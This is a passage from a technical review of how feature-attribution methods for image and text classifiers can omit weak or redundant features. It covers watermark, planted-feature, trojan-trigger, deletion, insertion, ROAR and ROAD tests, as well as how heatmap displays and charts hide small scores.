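|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Uninformative | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
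| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Networks trained with informative watermarks lost more than 13 points when the watermark no longer indicated the class, so they must have relied on it. Those trained with uninformative watermarks did about equally well on all three tests.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. They divided the average absolute score of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole picture. A value of 2 means these pixels scored twice as high as the average pixel. The next table shows the results for cats, first without the watermark and then with it. The figures for watermarked dogs are slightly lower.

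| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.06 / 1.38 | 1.08 / 1.36 | 1.24 / 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.11 / 1.89 | 1.03 / 1.72 | 1.17 / 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.10 / 1.87 | 1.03 / 1.70 | 1.16 / 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.17 / 1.97 | 1.08 / 1.76 | 1.19 / 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.01 / 2.11 | 0.99 / 1.77 | 1.13 / 3.18 |

Adding the watermark raised the score in every case. The score for an edge detector, which does not use the networks, rose similarly, from 1.07 to 1.79. The score depended much less on whether the watermark had been informative. For Integrated Gradients, for example, it was 1.89 if the watermark had been informative and 1.72 if it had not.

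In a statistical model covering all three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark explained between 45% (Deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation ($R^2$). Among networks trained with watermarks, whether the watermark was informative or uninformative explained only 2% to 3%. When the networks trained without watermarks were included, the kind of training explained between 8% (LRP-ε) and 31% (Deconvolution), so the maps did depend on the networks to some extent. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

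Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the colours encoded in reverse, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures contained the same information and the new networks were about equally accurate. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the area's score. The same happened with Integrated Gradients, except in networks trained without watermarks, where there was no visible change. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark a higher score.

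The multiplier explains the reversal well. In the reversed encoding, a pale watermark has values close to the all-zero baseline, so multiplying by the input shrinks its scores. This also affects LRP-ε, because in ReLU networks without constant terms it is equivalent to gradient × input.

In a second study, Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles in 30,000 photographs, with separate input channels for hue, lightness and saturation. For every method except Deconvolution, brightening a whole photograph raised the lightness channel's share of the score, and darkening it lowered that share, whether or not lightness had indicated the class in training.

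### How much of the watermark's score is due to salience

Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mainly on the salience of the test image rather than on what the model has learned. But some of the watermark's score probably reflects a real response. The networks trained without watermarks gave it the highest scores, and it lowered their AUROC from 89.8 on clean pictures to 87.1 when half the pictures had a watermark, and to 84.7 when most of the dogs and few of the cats had one. The larger drop in the second case suggests that the watermark shifted the average network's output toward "cat", although results varied by about 3 points between networks. The watermark may also have hidden part of the animal. Either way, the watermarked pixels changed the output, and a faithful map should show this.

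The networks trained with uninformative watermarks may have used them too. Suppose the brightness of an ear helps to identify a cat, but a watermark makes the ear look brighter than it is. A network could estimate the watermark's brightness from nearby pixels and subtract it. Those pixels carry no information about the class by themselves, but they help the network estimate the ear's true brightness. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, and a high score for it would be faithful to the network. Clark and colleagues reject this as the main cause of the high scores, because watermarks scored even higher for networks that had never seen one and so could not have learned to subtract it.

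The size of the effect still supports them. A perfect method might give the watermarked area a value of 2 when the watermark was present and the network had learned to rely on it, and 1 in the other three combinations of picture and training. Presence and training would then each explain a third of the variation. In the real data for those two kinds of training, presence explained 61% to 70% and training only 2% to 3%, even though the networks differed greatly in how much they relied on the watermark.

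Taking absolute values may have hidden part of the difference. If two watermark pixels score +2 and +2 in one network and +2 and −2 in another, the average absolute score is 2 in both, but the signed totals are 4 and 0. A network that had learned to associate the watermark with dogs might well give it a consistent sign, while one that used it for subtraction might give it mixed signs. In the parameter test, only the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores responded to the model. Comparing the watermark's signed totals, along with the change in each network's output when the watermark is added, would help settle whether absolute values hid a difference here. The finding still applies to the many heatmaps that show only absolute values.

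Clark and colleagues used a small network and the methods' default settings. They acknowledge that the scores also depend on what a model has learned and how novel a feature is. Their results are good evidence that a highlighted watermark doesn't prove a classifier has learned to use it as a clue, but weaker evidence that the maps hardly depend on the model.

The study measures excess scores, not omissions, but excess scores can cause omissions. If brightness doubles the score of a prominent feature, dividing the map by its maximum makes every other feature look half as strong. The reversed colours also show that a method can give a feature low scores purely because of how its values are encoded.

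### Planting a feature that the model must use

To measure what an attribution omits, we need to know which features the model uses. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) controlled this by randomly relabeling photographs of two similar bird species and then altering every picture whose new label was positive, for example by adding a watermark. Nothing in the original photographs predicted the new labels, so a network could beat guessing on new pictures only by detecting the alteration.

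They trained 100 networks this way, with five kinds of alteration: blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, noise and a watermark. About 70% of the networks were more than 95% accurate, so nearly all of the attribution should have gone to the altered area. SHAP, the best method, put an average of 69% there. The altered areas covered an average of 40% of the picture, so a map that spread its scores evenly would have put 40% there. SHAP was therefore only about halfway between an uninformative map and a perfect one.

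The methods often detected a watermark better than the absence of one, although the network could use either to predict the label. SHAP assigned more of the score to large watermarks than to small ones, even though the networks depended on both. None of the methods reliably found the less visible alterations, which a person inspecting the pictures would also be most likely to overlook.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept some of the original evidence. They preserved each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, so the bird alone could give an accuracy of at most $r$. For a network with perfect accuracy, the alteration's Shapley share of the improvement over guessing is then at least

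$$\frac{\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-r)\big]}{1-0.5} = 1.5 - r.$$

With $r = 0.8$, at least 70% of the credit should go to the alteration. As $r$ increased, SHAP's score for watermarks fell roughly as expected, but its scores for the other alterations showed no such trend. Plain gradients followed the expected range only in pictures that had a watermark.

A map that put its entire score on one watermark pixel would have 100% of its score inside the altered area but leave out the rest of the watermark, so this share doesn't measure coverage. Recall comes closer because it measures how many of the planted features a method finds.

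Zhou and colleagues measured recall for text. They gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network that learned this rule was more than 97% accurate. People often read a network's attention weights as attributions, since they determine how much each word contributes to its summary of the review. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of this network's attention, and an average of 10.3% over 11 training runs, so someone reading the weights would have had almost no chance of discovering the rule.

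Rationale models did much better. Like COMET, they select part of the input and predict from that part alone. Zhou and colleagues trained them to select between 7% and 15% of the words. With one exception, recall was close to the maximum, which is about 89% for a model limited to 7% of the words and 100% for one that can select all the articles. The exception mostly selected the first few words of each review. When only half of the articles were informative, the models missed some of those and selected uninformative ones instead.

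Any single article in these texts reveals the label, so the articles are redundant, and a model could reach full accuracy by using only one per review. A method that selects every article has found the planted evidence, but the model may not have needed all of it.

### Signals among noise and hidden triggers

*ChaosMining* (2024) extends the idea to numbers, images and sound. In its numerical datasets, the output depends only on a few known features, and the standard version adds 100 irrelevant ones. Each image contains a small photograph on a larger background of random noise or flowers, and each sound sample has a spoken command in one of its ten channels.

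For the numerical data, the benchmark takes a method's top-ranked features, as many as there are real ones, and counts how many are real. If five features are real and four of them are in the method's top five, both precision and recall are 80%. This penalizes a method that ranks a real but weak feature below the noise.

Plain gradients usually did best, ahead of Integrated Gradients, DeepLift (another method that compares the input with a baseline) and removing features one at a time. The multiplier may again be part of the reason. The features in the numerical data vary around zero, so any method that multiplies by the input gives a low score to a real feature that happens to be near zero. Removing features did better than gradients when the small photograph was always in the centre of a flower picture, possibly because removal tests whole patches instead of single pixels.

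The methods identified the real features better when the network predicted better. A low score can therefore mean either that the method missed a feature or that the network never learned it, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two.

Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on networks with trojans. A trojan is a planted weakness that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever a particular trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the picture. For pictures with a trigger, they measured each map's average error per pixel against a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except one, a simple method from 2013, almost always did worse than a blank map.

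The comparison with a blank map is only weak evidence against attribution methods. If the trigger covers 5% of the picture, a blank map has an average error of 0.05. A map that gives the trigger the correct value of 1 and everything else 0.06 has an error of 0.057, so it loses even though the trigger is clearly visible on it. A map that highlights a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else would beat the blank map. The score penalizes faint noise across the picture much more than omissions, so it can't show how much of the trigger a method finds.

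The visibility of a planted feature affects all of these tests. Clark and colleagues warn that a feature that stands out from its surroundings can make a method look better than it is, because the method may be responding to the contrast. They call for benchmarks in which the informative features blend into the background.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method, before relying on it, on models that are certain to use a known feature. A bright watermark is the easiest feature for a method to highlight, so to reveal omissions, the test should include features that are faint, dark or smooth, and one whose absence the model treats as evidence.

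## What deletion, insertion and retraining tests reveal about omitted features

Randomization tests show only whether a map depends on the model, and tests with planted features require training a special network. To check a map of an ordinary network, researchers usually remove or restore parts of the image in order of their scores and record how the output changes. Whether such a test detects an omitted feature depends on the model as well as the map.

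### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test replaces an image's pixels with a reference, such as black or a blur, starting with the highest-scoring pixels. The insertion test starts from the reference and restores the pixels in the same order. Both tests track the class probability as the pixels change and measure the area under its curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

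Consider an image of ten equal patches. One patch adds 6 to the raw score, three add 1 each, and six add nothing. With $s$ as the sum over the visible patches, the class probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - 3)}}.$$

A complete map ranks all four useful patches first, while an incomplete map ranks only the strongest one first and puts the three weak ones below the six useless ones.

Inserting the first patch raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.95 for both maps. The weak patches can add less than 0.05 more, so their order barely affects the area under the curve, which is 0.94 for the complete map and 0.92 for the incomplete one. Deleting the strongest patch lowers the probability from nearly 1 to 0.50, where it is most sensitive to further changes in the score. With the complete map, the next deletions lower it to 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05, while with the incomplete map it stays at 0.50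 for six more deletions. The areas are 0.17 and 0.44, so deletion reveals the omission much more clearly than insertion does.

Raising the threshold from 3 to 6 reverses this. The strongest patch alone now gives a probability of only 0.50, so the weak patches matter under insertion. Removing the strongest patch lowers the probability to 0.05, so removing the weak patches afterward changes little under deletion. Each cell in the table below gives the complete map's result first and the incomplete map's second. The last two rows describe tests with a fixed cut-off, which are explained later.

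| Test | Threshold 3 | Threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.56 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.17 / 0.44 | 0.06 / 0.08 |
| Comprehensiveness, top 4 (higher is better) | 0.95 / 0.50 | 0.95 / 0.91 |
| Sufficiency, top 4 (lower is better) | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.45 |

Plotting the raw score instead of the probability removes the dependence on the threshold. The insertion areas are then 7.95 and 6.15, and the deletion areas are 1.05 and 2.85, a difference of 1.8 in both tests. The differences match exactly only because the raw score here is a simple sum, but the check takes little compute for any model.

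Neither test can detect that a map shows a weak feature too faintly to see. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn to Rank* that both areas depend only on the order of the scores. If the complete map gave the strongest patch 6 and the weak patches 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, its areas would not change, although nobody would notice the weak patches in the heatmap.

Redundant features can make the insertion and deletion tests favor different rankings. In the earlier sheep model, $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.2x_3$, the head or the wool is enough and the grass adds a little, and no ranking is best on both tests. Ranking the head, then the wool, then the grass gives an insertion area of 0.87 and a deletion area of 0.67. Moving the wool to last place raises both to 0.93, which is better for insertion and worse for deletion. Insertion favors ranking the wool last because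 it adds nothing once the head is visible, and a search for a small sufficient set, such as SEAMS, leaves it until the end for the same reason. Deletion favors ranking the head and the wool first because the output stays high until both are removed.

### Removing the lowest scores first

Another test removes the least relevant pixels first, so a good ranking should keep the output high for as long as possible. If the replacement is the same as in the insertion test, this produces the same images in reverse order, so the area under the curve is the same. An early drop in the curve is the most direct sign that a map has ranked useful features too low. With the complete map, the raw score stays at 9 through the first six removals, while with the incomplete map it falls immediately to 8, 7 and 6.

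A flat start is weaker evidence, because removing the wool first could have no effect while the head is still there. Measuring accuracy instead of the score also hides small losses. If the classifier in the ten-patch example answers "sheep" whenever the probability is above 0.5, its answer at a threshold of 3 does not change until the strongest patch is removed.

Tests with a fixed cut-off need fewer runs. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after removing the top $k$ features, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those features. At $k = 1$, the two maps score the same because both rank the same patch first. At $k = 4$, comprehensiveness reveals the omission when the threshold is 3, and sufficiency reveals it when the threshold is 6. Despite its name, comprehensiveness measures coverage only when $k$ is close to the number of features the model uses, which is usually unknown.

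### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar image

A photograph with hundreds of grey pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may drop because of the damage itself rather than the loss of evidence. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so the altered photographs still contained most of the evidence.

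Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It computes an attribution map for every training and test image, replaces the top-scoring pixels, trains new networks from scratch on the modified images and measures their accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better attribution method. They replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels, in five steps, and trained five networks at each step. They compared each method with random removal and with an edge detector.

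Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal at every level of removal on three datasets, although they had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad did no better, but two variants of it, which square the noisy gradients before averaging or take their variance, did far better than random. These variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and retraining, but this hardly separated the methods, probably because many different subsets of pixels are enough to recognize an object.

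Hooker and colleagues also used artificial data to argue for retraining. Only 4 of the 16 features carried a signal about the label, but all 16 shared a source of noise. The researchers ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the bad ranking look good. When they retrained the model after removing features, accuracy held until they began removing the informative ones.

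Part of the early fall was real, however. The best linear fit to such data also gives weight to the uninformative features, because it can use them to estimate and subtract the shared noise. They are suppressors, like the pixels around a watermark that help a network correct for it. Removing them harms the original model's predictions, but a new model can learn to predict without them, so ROAR scores them as unimportant. ROAR therefore measures how much information the removed features carried about the label beyond what remains, which can differ from what the original model used.

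### How retraining hides redundant features

Redundancy makes this difference large. In the earlier digit-and-photograph experiment, networks depended on the digit alone, although they could have learned the photographs. A map that correctly assigned all of its score to the digit would do badly on ROAR, because networks retrained without the digit would learn the photographs instead.

Retraining can also hide the difference between a partial and a total omission. Suppose a classifier uses both the head and the wool, and either is enough for a new network. One map ranks the head first and the wool last, while another ranks both last. With either map, accuracy after retraining holds until the final removal, so the map that identifies the head scores no better than the one that misses both features.

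Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained model's accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. They remove different fractions of the pixels so that a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal when the last copy disappears. Such a drop shows that redundancy exists, but only tests on the original model can show which copies that model uses.

### When the shape of the hole gives away the class

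*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes another problem with retraining. If the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right, a grey patch covering the object still shows where it was. A new network can predict the class from the position of the patch, so accuracy stays high and a good attribution map gets a bad result.

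With $C$ as the class, $M$ as the mask that marks the removed pixels and $x'$ as the altered image, they separate the effects using mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the evidence in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the evidence in the mask. The third offsets the second, but falls to zero if the mask is plainly visible in the altered image, as when every removed pixel has the same colour.

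On CIFAR-10, a network given only the masks, without pixel values, classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for full images. This may partly explain why Hooker and colleagues' basic methods did worse than random removal, since a random mask contains no information about the class.

Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four adjacent pixels by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are both missing, it solves for their values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the exact averages.

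They ranked eight attribution methods with different versions of the test and calculated the correlations between the rankings.

| Rankings compared | One fixed colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
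| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the ranking of attribution methods depended heavily on the order of removal. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, for example, was the worst of four related methods when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first and the best when the lowest-scoring were removed first. When the pixels were filled with averages of their neighbours, it was the best of the four in both orders. With this filling, retraining made little difference, so ROAD leaves it out, which cuts the time to test one method from more than an hour to about half a minute.

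The remaining disagreement between the two removal orders may be useful. Rong and colleagues note that a method can be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels, and removing the lowest-scored pixels first tests that ability. Someone worried about omissions should give the result of that test more weight.

Filling deleted pixels with averages of their surroundings introduces its own bias towards maps that highlight solid patches. If a map highlights every second pixel of the sheep's head, the averages largely rebuild the head, and the model's output hardly changes. A map that highlights one solid patch over the head scores much better. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD.

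*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that, on CIFAR-10, ROAR accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed when Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP or Guided Backpropagation ranked them. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, which produce smooth maps, did slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. Smoothing raises the scores of pixels next to a dominant feature without adding information about the model, and it does nothing for a weak feature elsewhere in the picture.

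### Correcting the model's reaction to missing patches

Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a model's predictions when parts of the input are missing. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* illustrates it with a classifier that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out patches away from the tumour changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. The paper measures the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and incomplete inputs.

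Such a shift can distort removal-based maps as well as the tests of them. Suppose that, in another classifier, covering any patch in black adds 0.5 to the score for "tumour", on top of the effect of losing the patch's contents. Covering a patch that supplies 0.3 of evidence for "tumour" would then raise the score by 0.2. The map would give that patch −0.2, as if it were evidence against "tumour", and a heatmap that hides negative values would omit it.

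The paper's correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its raw class scores $z$ with a linear formula, $Wz + b$. It fits $W$ and $b$ so that the adjusted prediction for an incomplete input matches the model's original prediction for the complete one. Because the bias varies with how much of the input is missing, the paper recommends fitting a separate correction for each level. On chest X-rays, MCal reduced the measured bias from 0.170 to 0.009, compared with 0.027 for retraining, but retraining did better on brain scans.

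In the example with the constant shift, MCal could restore the weak patch, because $b$ can cancel any shift that depends only on the number of black patches. But it adjusts the class scores without using the image, so it can't correct a reaction to one particular patch. It also learns to preserve the original prediction even when the random patches cover the tumour, which could shrink real effects along with false ones.

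The paper reports that LIME and SHAP rankings have better sufficiency on the corrected model for brain scans. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because sufficiency measures how well a few features preserve the prediction, and the correction trains the model to preserve its predictions on incomplete inputs. The correction would therefore tend to improve sufficiency for any ranking, even a random one.

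### Comparing the top of the map with the bottom

ROAR examines what is left after the top pixels go. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compare the two ends of the ranking directly. Their measure, DiffROAR, trains one set of networks on only the top $k$ per cent of each image's pixels and another on only the bottom $k$ per cent:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k).$$

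A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative value means the pixels ranked lowest carry more usable information about the class than those ranked highest.

They applied it to plain gradients. For a small fully connected network, the values were positive on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, but mostly no better than those for a random ranking on pictures of clothing. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the values were negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, which means the maps ranked better evidence below worse evidence.

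Results were very different for adversarially trained networks, which are taught to give the right answer on images altered slightly to make the network fail. Their gradients had positive values on all four datasets, and the values rose as the alterations in training became stronger. On the house numbers with $k = 10$, the values were roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the ordinary network's.

DiffROAR, like ROAR, measures how much information pixels carry about the label, so the lowest-ranked pixels may be informative even if the original network doesn't use them. To settle this, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, in which each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is in the top block in half of the images.

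The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they relied on the digit. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both the digit and the pattern. The gradients of new networks trained on images with the digit always at the top highlighted only the digit. Adversarially trained networks' gradients did so even when the digit's position varied.

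Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage when a map for one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images. They proved that it can occur in a simplified case where each example has $d$ blocks and the signal appears in just one of the first $d/2$. For an idealized network with one very wide hidden layer, there is an optimal solution whose gradient has the same size in each of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero in the rest. With ten blocks, the one containing the signal gets only a fifth of the total.

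The gradient correctly shows that a digit in the other block would affect the output, but it does not show which block supplied the evidence in this image. In the simplified data, multiplying the gradient by the input would remove nearly all of the leakage, because the empty blocks are close to zero. But this multiplication also hides a black muzzle when the baseline is black. Adversarial training produces a different network, so its maps provide little information about the original.

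### Maps optimized for the test

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) tested whether a high insertion area guarantees a faithful map by optimizing the area directly. For each image, they optimized a series of nested masks to maximize the class score of the visible part at each size, then averaged the masks into a map.

The table shows their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For the last column, they switched off the internal channels that most strongly supported the prediction for the whole image until the class probability had halved, then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. The column gives the share of the insertion area that remained.

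| Map | Insertion | Deletion | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.43 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.516 | 0.149 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | – |
| Optimized for insertion | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.82 |
| Optimized, strict constraint | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.42 |
| Optimized, looser constraint | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.46 |

The optimized maps got by far the best insertion result, but they were fragmented and noisy, and most of their score remained when the channels behind the original prediction were switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method. Zhang and McMillan attribute the remaining score to pathway rerouting, in which the network reaches the right answer from the partial image through other internal features. When they started from an entirely black image, the optimization still produced the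 requested class for at least 92.8% of targets in every network they tried. The image contained no object, so the pattern created by the masking must have driven the output.

Such a map could omit the features that mattered in the original photograph and still get an excellent insertion score. The proposed remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimization step that would push an internal activation further from its value for the whole image. A looser version blocks only increases in units that were inactive for the whole image. Both versions lost much of the gain in insertion score and returned the surviving share to the level of established methods.

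These measures compare attribution methods but do not establish that a particular map is correct. The result depends on which layer the researchers examine, when they stop removing channels and what they put in place of the removed channels. In a vision transformer, a version of the test that masks image patches did not distinguish the optimized maps from those of two established methods, although the black-image test still did.

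Integrated Gradients has the best deletion result and the worst insertion result in the table. ROAR suggests this may be because removing scattered pixels with large gradients disturbs the original network without taking away much information, since the neighbouring pixels remain. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which the method ranked highest by one test often came last in another, and they recommend reporting several tests and where they disagree.

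Schinagl and colleagues optimize for both tests but leave less room for such tricks. They train a separate network to produce maps for a given classifier, with deletion and insertion as the training objective. Because the order of pixels changes in jumps, they replace it with a smooth approximation during training. They also rank square regions instead of pixels and keep changing the size and position of the grid, because a network that ranks single pixels could exploit fine patterns to which the classifier is vulnerable.

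For a vision transformer on ImageNet, Schinagl and colleagues' maps had an insertion area of 0.611 and a deletion area of 0.138, compared with 0.554 and 0.186 for Integrated Gradients. Three steps of further optimization per image improved the areas to 0.649 and 0.122. Schinagl and colleagues call both tests proxies for explanation quality. They report that other measures, including ROAD and overlap with outlined objects, also show the improvement, but like insertion and deletion, these don't measure the classifier's internal computation.

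Schinagl and colleagues explain that the objective favours compact maps because both areas improve most when the output changes steeply after the first few regions. This makes the maps easy to read, but training on these tests does little to make a method rank a weak or redundant feature correctly if the output has already levelled off before that feature is deleted or inserted.

### Completeness as a test

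A map can satisfy the completeness axiom, which requires the scores to add up to the whole change in output, and still omit weak evidence. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom by construction, but *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that the method still did poorly on ROAR. Rescaling can also make almost any map pass, and *Soft Local Completeness* points out that this includes a completely flat one. In the ten-patch example, where the raw score rises by 9 in all, a map with 0.9 for every patch passes, and so does a map with 9 for the strongest patch and 0 for the weak ones.

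The paper proposes checking the totals for parts of the image instead. It shows the model many random subsets of patches and compares the change in output from the baseline with the sum of the scores in each subset. For a subset $m$ with $|m|$ visible elements, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{|m|}\Big(f(x_m) - f(x') - \sum_{i \in m} \phi_i\Big)^2,$$

where $x_m$ is the image with only that subset visible and $x'$ is the baseline. If only the three weak patches are visible, the raw score rises by 3. The map that credits only the strongest patch predicts 0, so this test exposes the omission. The flat map predicts 2.7, which is nearly right, but fails when only the strongest patch is visible. It then predicts 0.9, and the true rise is 6.

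Redundant features also stay on the map. If the head, the wool and the two together each raise the output by 1, no pair of scores can match all three results. The scores with the smallest total penalty are 0.75 each, which add up to 1.5 instead of the 1 that the completeness axiom requires.

The method based on this idea did well on FunnyBirds, a test with artificial birds whose parts researchers can remove one at a time. Training includes images of incomplete birds, so removing a part doesn't produce an unfamiliar kind of image. The method scored 0.78 for ResNet-50, against 0.73 for the next best method, and 0.88 for a vision transformer, against 0.87.

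It can still lose weak features because it penalizes the absolute size of the scores to keep the maps focused. This penalty pushes small scores to zero before large ones. Comparing maps made with and without the penalty would help anyone using the method to look for omissions.

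## What readers see in a map and what they conclude from it

Even if an attribution method scores every weak feature correctly, readers may never notice those scores. They see the scores as colours or bars, and the usual displays make large values stand out.

### How a display hides small scores

Suppose a method divides the sheep photograph into twelve regions and scores them as follows:

| Region | Head | Back | Flank | Neck | Tail | Four legs | Three patches of grass |
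|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 1 |

The scores add up to 100. The legs contribute 14 between them, more than the back does, but most displays lose them:

| Display | Regions still visible | Share of the total hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal colour bands from 0 to the maximum | Head, back, flank, neck, tail | 19% |
| Lower limit at the 25th percentile | All except the grass | 5% |
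| Threshold at 20% of the maximum | Head, back | 38% |
| Bar chart of the top five | Head, back, flank, neck, tail | 19% |

Each colour band is 5 points wide, so the legs, with a score of 4, get the same colour as an empty sky. A smooth colour scale would hardly help, because 4 is only 8% of the way up the scale.

Percentile clipping gives the darkest colour to scores below a lower limit and the brightest to scores above an upper one. The lower limit hides weak features, but the upper one can make them visible. Capping the scores at 12 would place a leg with a score of 4 a third of the way up the scale, although the head would then look no stronger than the back. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) scales its example maps between the 1st and 99.5th percentiles. On a map of 320 × 320 pixels, the top half per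 cent is 512 pixels, about the area of a square 23 pixels wide. If the dominant spot is larger than that, the upper limit is one of the scores within it, and the rest of the map stays faint.

A top-five chart can leave out nearly everything. Suppose one feature scores 10 and each of $n$ others scores 1. The chart shows the dominant feature and four of the others, so the share it omits is

$$\frac{n-4}{n+10}.$$

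A chart of the top five features omits 30% of the total score when there are 10 weak features, 77% when there are 50 and 93% when there are 200, yet the three charts look identical. In general, if $d$ features have scores of zero or more, the top five hold at least $5/d$ of the total, so a chart for 100 features can omit up to 95% of it.

The simplest fix is a sixth bar for the total of all other features. If some of their scores are negative, the chart needs separate bars for the positive and negative totals, because +30 and −28 would otherwise appear as +2.

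Colouring regions by rank makes the legs visible, but it puts the head only one step above the back and makes meaningless differences between tiny scores look real. A logarithmic scale from 1 to 50 keeps more of the proportions and puts a leg with a score of 4 about 35% of the way up. It can't show zero, so the designer has to choose the smallest score to display. The designer could base that choice on how much the small scores vary when the method is run several times.

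Grouping works best in this example. Adding up the scores in each group gives five bars that account for the whole total: 50 for the head, 26 for the back, flank and neck together, 14 for the legs, 5 for the tail and 5 for the grass.

Colours may affect decisions too. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a questionnaire in which 16 spine surgeons, radiologists and other clinicians diagnosed more accurately and with more confidence when class activation maps had traditional colour schemes. The sample is small, and the result doesn't show whether the clinicians noticed more of the weak regions.

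### Whether maps help people predict a model

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* tested how useful maps were to 1,150 people recruited online. Participants studied photographs labelled with a model's answers, and most groups also saw a map for each photograph. After every five examples, they predicted the model's answers for seven new photographs without maps. The utility score compares their accuracy over three rounds with the accuracy of people who never saw maps, so a score of 1 means no benefit.

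In the first of three tasks, a model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a model distinguished the leaves of two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard ImageNet network often confuses, and half of the answers participants saw were wrong.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
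|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Map of visual salience, made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves. In the last round, people who had trained with it predicted 84% of the model's answers, compared with 63% for people without maps. No method helped with the foxes.

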